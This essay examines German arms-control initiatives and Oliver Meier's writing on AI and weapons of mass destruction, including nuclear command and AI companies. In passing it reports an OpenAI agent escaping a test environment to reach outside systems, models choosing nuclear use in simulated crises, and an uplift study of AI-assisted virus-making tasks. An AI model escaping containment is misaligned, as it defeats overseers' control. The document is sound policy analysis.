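The staff chose three examples to show their political influence. Kütt and American partners had built a virtual-reality simulation of a US president deciding on nuclear retaliation. Pia Fuhrhop, Ulrich Kühn and Meier had proposed withdrawing American nuclear weapons from Germany, along with a pause in nuclear build-up by NATO and Russia. Graef had studied the crisis of the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, which lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. His recommendations appeared almost unchanged in a parliamentary motion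 by the governing parties. Graef's example is the most impressive, but none of the three is about regulating a new weapon. The staff also acknowledged that they had studied selected technologies but not yet the combined effect of rapid technological change on arms control.

### What Meier wrote about it

Meier commented on the initiative while working at IFSH. *Yes, we can?* (Meier 2020), a policy brief he wrote alone in July, starts from the problem that Russia and the United States had turned against multilateral arms control. Russia was shielding Syria after its chemical attacks, and Russian agents had used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The United States had left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and was about to leave the Open Skies Treaty. Meier argues that Europeans can do little about treaties between Washington and Moscow, but that they have a say in many multilateral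 treaties and a strong interest in keeping them.

Europeans had at first mostly tried to gain time, but by 2020 Meier saw a more confident policy. They were putting their own security interests first, criticising treaty violations by the United States as well as Russia, and looking for their own solutions. They were also keeping arms control separate from other disputes, so that Britain, France and Germany could work with Russia and China to preserve the Iran agreement without the United States.

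The technology initiative is one of Meier's two examples of Europeans finding their own solutions. He says in a single sentence that the "Capturing Technology" project, supported by the Foreign Office, was looking for new answers to technological challenges, but he doesn't say it had found any. He calls the second example "more important still" ("Wichtiger noch"). Europeans were pushing hard for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to have new means of identifying those behind chemical attacks and holding them to account, although Moscow accused the OPCW of bias and threatened to block its work.

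Meier's ranking of the OPCW investigations above the technology conferences is sensible, even though one might expect him to favour the OPCW because he was a chemical weapons specialist. The investigations dealt with attacks that had already happened and a rule that nearly every state had accepted, while the conferences were still working out what the rules should be.

Meier admitted that the new European policy was mostly improvised. To make it last, he wanted a comprehensive EU strategy to replace one from 2003, protection from American sanctions for European companies that trade with Iran, and more European money for disarmament organisations to make them harder for great powers to manipulate. None of these measures is specific to new technology. In November, after Joe Biden's election, Meier (2020) repeated in English that Europe still needed to act more independently, because American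 policy might swing back.

Some of Meier's optimism didn't last. He had noted that Europeans seemed willing to keep Open Skies going with Russia after the Americans left. Less than a year later, Fichtlscherer and colleagues reported that Russia had announced its own withdrawal and that the treaty was close to collapse.

In that report, Meier and his co-authors also assessed the technology initiative. They counted the "Rethinking Arms Control" conferences among Germany's early successes in multilateral diplomacy, but said it was time to turn these into concrete results, implying that there had been few so far. They were blunter about German policy elsewhere, calling it inconsistent to urge Iran to renounce nuclear weapons while Germany kept its own role in NATO's nuclear arrangements. In 2024 Meier praised Germany's pioneering role on technology and arms control, but he did so in an essay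 for the ministry's own conference, where harsh criticism was unlikely.

### Who assesses the ministry

The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) was sceptical of Maas's initiative as early as 2019. DGAP's *German Arms Control Leadership* discusses it alongside Foreign Minister Frank-Walter Steinmeier's 2016 attempt to revive conventional arms control in Europe, under the heading "New German Initiatives Struggle to Make Headway." DGAP saw Germany as caught between its traditional idea of arms control, restricting and limiting weapons, and a world in which that had become harder.

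Greenpeace later commissioned the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF) to examine ten years of German initiatives. PRIF's *Germany's Arms Control Policy Initiatives* introduces the study, which came out in December 2023 and covers topics from nuclear weapons to new technologies. PRIF considered an active German policy necessary because of Russia's war against Ukraine, but accepted that much of it could begin only after the war. If so, part of what the initiative failed to achieve after 2022 was beyond Germany's control, though the war can't explain the limited results before then.

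The ministry also funds two of the institutes that assess German policy. Besides the IFSH project, it has funded doctoral researchers at PRIF since about 2019, under a programme described in PRIF's *Engage in Dialogue* (2024). The obvious risk is that researchers will soften their criticism of a ministry that may renew their grants. The IFSH staff agreed their targets with the ministry and met its planning staff every year. Their review ends with ideas for research after the grant runs out.

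The money did not stop them from speaking out, however. The same review says that Germany has no official arms control strategy and often settles for moderating, because any initiative must first avoid a serious quarrel in NATO. The Foreign Office criticized the proposal by Fuhrhop, Kühn and Meier on American nuclear weapons. The funding is more likely to affect which subjects researchers choose, since paying for research on technology leads to more of it.

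### From 2024 to 2026

The third conference took place in Berlin on 28 June 2024, under Maas's successor Annalena Baerbock, and dealt only with AI and weapons of mass destruction. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) says that 190 experts attended and that OPCW head Fernando Arias gave one of the opening speeches. The narrower topic brought the series closer to the treaties that Meier had considered more important in 2020. Anja Dahlmann of IFSH, who moderated the discussion of nuclear weapons, concluded that political declarations on the responsible use of AI were a start but needed more work (IFSH).

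The ministry also still funds CNTR, a research cluster in which PRIF and the universities of Darmstadt and Giessen study what new science and technology mean for arms control. The funding runs from 2023 to 2027. According to PRIF's *Wie KI die globale Sicherheit beeinflusst* (2025), the cluster published a report on AI and global security in November 2025. The cluster may be the initiative's most durable result, because Germany had been running out of people who could do such work.

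War now takes up much more of the ministry's attention. In March 2026 it hosted NATO's annual conference on weapons of mass destruction and arms control. In his opening speech, *Eröffnungsrede von Staatssekretär Dr. Géza Andreas von Geyr*, von Geyr (2026) noted that a war in the Middle East and the Gulf was in its fourth day and Russia's war against Ukraine in its 1,468th. Three months later, in the Friedensgutachten (2026), German peace research institutes called for cooperative, forward-looking and adaptable regulation of dual-use technology, which was much the same as what Maas had asked for in 2019.

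## Meier on artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction

Meier's main text on AI is the European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024), a short essay he wrote alone for the ministry's Berlin conference that June. He writes that AI could make weapons of mass destruction more dangerous by speeding up their development, helping people who couldn't have built them before, and making governments readier to use them. He is most worried about nuclear use, particularly about nuclear command and control, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces.

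### Faster weapons development

Meier's main evidence is a chemistry experiment by Filippa Lentzos and colleagues, in which software took less than six hours to list 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Meier writes that these were likely more toxic than publicly known chemical warfare agents. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, gives a more careful account. The list included known warfare agents as well as new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic, and nobody made or tested any of them. The experiment therefore showed that software can find candidate molecules quickly, but producing a weapon would take further steps.

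AI's effect is probably smaller for nuclear weapons. Meier thinks AI could help optimise uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, but he says both remain expensive and need large industrial plants. AI would therefore mostly help states that already have these plants. This weakens his suggestion that AI could help people who don't know how to produce these materials acquire the capability, because they would also lack the plants.

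### Help for beginners

Meier also warned that AI could advise people on building weapons from scratch, and that the limits companies put on their models' answers would eventually fail. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such help works in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters.

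AI made little difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group got further at almost every intermediate step, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial can't settle the matter, because so few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models it used are now more than a year old. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the AI company Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November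 it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Meier's warning is more plausible now than when he wrote it, though Anthropic's precaution doesn't prove that a beginner could succeed.

### Nuclear command

According to Meier, all nuclear weapon states had begun to integrate AI into nuclear command and control by 2024. He accepts that AI can help leaders understand a crisis. But the data may be incomplete or manipulated, and secrecy about the systems may make a rival fear a disarming strike. The nuclear powers agree that a human must stay in the loop, but Meier notes that they may understand human control very differently.

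*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that people worry too much about machines launching missiles. It says that no leader would give up the most important decision of their life, that enemies could fool the software, and that there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions. However, Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, some government may see a reason to automate.

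However, Meier never predicted that a machine would start the war by itself, and AI Frontiers raises much of the same concern as he does. It predicts that AI will make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and faster operations. Hypersonic gliders, for example, could cut the time available for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

How far AI has entered nuclear command is a harder question. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Neither account supports Meier's claim about all nuclear weapon states.

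It may not matter much whether AI is inside the launch system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI used to analyse intelligence or support targeting can influence how leaders interpret a warning. Kimball adds that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. A president with full authority over the launch could still choose from options that software had drawn up.

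Meier also feared that AI trained for military use would favour fighting over avoiding war. In a King's College London study that AI Frontiers discusses, language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. That fits his fear, but the models made the decisions themselves, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model advises a human who can reject its advice.

### What Meier wants to slow down

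Meier calls trying to slow AI's development "a fool's errand". He wants instead to slow its integration into research, production and military planning for weapons of mass destruction, and to stop AI in conventional forces from spreading to these weapons. This aim is more realistic because programmes for such weapons are few, governments run most of them, and treaties already ban the chemical and biological ones. AI as a whole has far too many civilian users for the same approach.

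Weapons programmes and civilian users may want the same models. AI Frontiers reports that armed forces are bringing civilian language models into their systems. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), describes AI as already embedded in intelligence analysis, military planning and cyber operations. He concludes that AI and nuclear weapons need different instruments, since states can reduce and eventually eliminate warhead stockpiles but can't do that with a general-purpose technology. The same overlap exists in biology, where growing cells, one of the tasks in the 2026 trial, is also routine in medical research.

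It is therefore too late to keep civilian models out of military work altogether, but states can still limit what a model is connected to. Gryazin wants layered "firebreaks" that keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorised role. He points to a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside systems, though he says this doesn't show that such a model could penetrate nuclear command. In biology, a company could reserve a model's most sensitive help for laboratories it has checked, but only if it has not published the model.

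### The tools he proposes

Meier starts with the general purpose criterion for chemical and biological weapons. Its ban applies whether or not AI helped to create an agent, but someone still has to discover that a small group is making one. No comparable ban binds the nuclear-armed states.

International humanitarian law also limits military AI, because it prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate force. Meier hoped that the CCW talks on autonomous weapons would clarify what this requires, and that the results would also apply to weapons of mass destruction. The earlier mandate for the talks ran to the end of 2026. In November of that year, states gave themselves until 2028 to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding, so Meier can't yet rely much on the talks.

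Failsafe reviews are his most practical proposal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Gryazin proposes that they check whether anyone could corrupt the data, whether responsibility is clear and whether humans can interrupt an automated process. A government can begin a review without waiting for its rivals, but they learn nothing from it if it is secret. A secret review therefore makes accidents less likely without easing fears of a first strike. Kimball's proposal that nuclear-armed states report regularly on their use of AI would partly fix this.

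Meier also suggests that nuclear weapon states pledge not to use AI to interfere with an adversary's nuclear command. Such a pledge is easy to make and nearly impossible to verify. It is also oddly narrow, because an attack on nuclear command is just as frightening if it uses ordinary software. In 2021, Meier and his co-authors called for a ban on all cyber operations against these systems, which makes more sense.

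Meier wants "maximum transparency" about biodefence experiments that use AI, because other states can easily mistake them for work on weapons. Some results are too dangerous to publish, and the researchers behind the toxic-molecule experiment had good reason to withhold operational details. States could still announce an experiment, explain its purpose and admit foreign observers.

Finally, Meier thinks AI can help with verification by searching large datasets for unusual patterns that might indicate cheating. He complains that this use gets too little research. It is promising where data is plentiful, but software has few known cases of cheating to learn from, so false alarms are likely. An alarm is also of limited use if inspectors have no right to visit the site.

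### Declarations and summits

Meier placed some hope in soft law. He praised the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, a US initiative, for confirming that international law applies. He also thought the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) could help establish "the rules of the game".

Both have since lost American support. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that work on the Political Declaration stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, nobody has rescinded it, but it gets little attention. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy permits "any lawful use".

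The third REAIM summit took place in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Later that month, RSIS (2026) counted 40 signatories, compared with more than 60 for the previous summit's document. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) but not the United States, China or Russia. No nuclear-armed state supported the UN resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that Mexico introduced in October 2025.

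Meier hoped mainly for an understanding between the United States and China, which he called the single most important measure to slow the AI race. In 2024 he noted that China was hesitating to hold talks. That September China declined to endorse the second REAIM document, mainly because of its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Two months later Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China may have objected less to the principle than to accepting it at a summit where others had written the text.

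Talks have continued under Donald Trump. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

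The agreement is close to what Meier asked for on paper, but it hasn't slowed the AI race. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and in the same week Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Apparently the two countries can agree on a limit for military AI while still racing to build better AI. That fits Meier's distinction between AI and its military uses better than it fits his hope that an understanding would slow the race.

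### The 2026 commentary on AI companies

In June 2026 Meier, again as sole author, wrote a much angrier piece, the European Leadership Network's *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?* Pope Leo XIV had invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak at the Vatican presentation of his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and Meier thought Olah had wasted the opportunity.

Meier begins with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, later used their prestige to promote controls on nuclear weapons, and some suffered badly for it. Meier thinks Olah could have had "an Oppenheimer moment" by accepting the industry's responsibility and proposing ways to reduce the risks.

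The comparison offers a useful standard of personal courage, but the scientists had to persuade the American government, which owned the bomb, whereas Olah helped to found one of the private companies that own the leading AI models. He had more power than the scientists to change what his own organisation did, and more money at stake. Meier also concedes that the scientists failed to prevent an arms race, so their example doesn't show that a braver speech would have achieved much.

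Meier agrees with the Pope that the people who run and work for AI companies bear primary responsibility for AI's effects. He accuses Olah of evading that responsibility by blaming "incentives" and leaving it to outsiders to insist that companies do the right thing. He also objects that Olah asked the Church to deal with the consequences for poor countries and for young people's minds.

The full text (Anthropic, 2026) is somewhat better than Meier suggests. Olah says that every leading AI company, including his own, faces commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asks for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He also names governments among those who should "push events in a better direction", a point Meier leaves out. The Manhattan Project scientists were also asking governments to act. But Meier is right that Olah offers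 no specific rule or commitment. Olah's claim that a lab can't answer questions about human flourishing is reasonable as philosophy, but a company can study whether its own product harms children.

Meier next complains, correctly, that Olah didn't mention war, although the Pope had warned about autonomous weapons and nuclear risk. Meier finds the omission especially strange because, by his account, Anthropic had refused a Pentagon demand to abandon its principles on human control in warfare. He asks whether Olah kept quiet because Anthropic had still supported the American war against Iran, or because it wanted to do business with the Pentagon again, but he offers no evidence about Olah's motives. Olah had seven minutes and may have chosen other subjects.

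Meier concludes that companies won't help and that governments must impose rules on them, as they do with other new technologies. A single speech by a co-founder is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry. Olah's admission better supports Meier's conclusion, because if commercial pressure influences even well-meaning companies, the public shouldn't depend on their good intentions.

Meier's title recommends counting the private sector out, but binding rules don't require that. Gryazin, writing for the same think tank seven weeks later, also wants governments to make the rules, but expects developers to provide transparency, access for testing and systems that others can monitor and halt. Regulators can't do much without this cooperation from developers.

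Meier had earlier been friendlier to companies. In 2013 he wanted to involve them in non-proliferation. In 2024 he called it an advantage for regulation that a few big companies dominated the market, and noted that they probably had more political influence than some small states. In 2026 he quoted the Pope's warning that power in a few hands tends to escape public oversight. Both views can be true, because a government has fewer companies to inspect in a concentrated market, but those companies are better able to resist it. Meier also quotes with apparent approval the Pope's call for politics "capable of slowing things down", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark about a fool's errand.

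Events since June count against Meier's claim that companies won't help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks's suspicion has some basis, because expensive requirements can keep smaller competitors out. Meier might share it, but it doesn't justify having no rules, since almost any rule will suit some companies better than others.

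The American government has so far been less eager to regulate AI than Meier hoped. AI companies signed a White House accord with Trump in September 2026, but it is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps are useful, but the accord leaves the public relying on companies' promises, which Meier wanted to avoid.

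Relying on governments to prevent nuclear war is a problem because they both control the arsenals and buy military AI. In Meier's account of the Pentagon dispute, the company wanted to keep limits on the use of AI in war and the government wanted to remove them. A law on how companies train and test their models wouldn't restrict how a defence ministry uses them.
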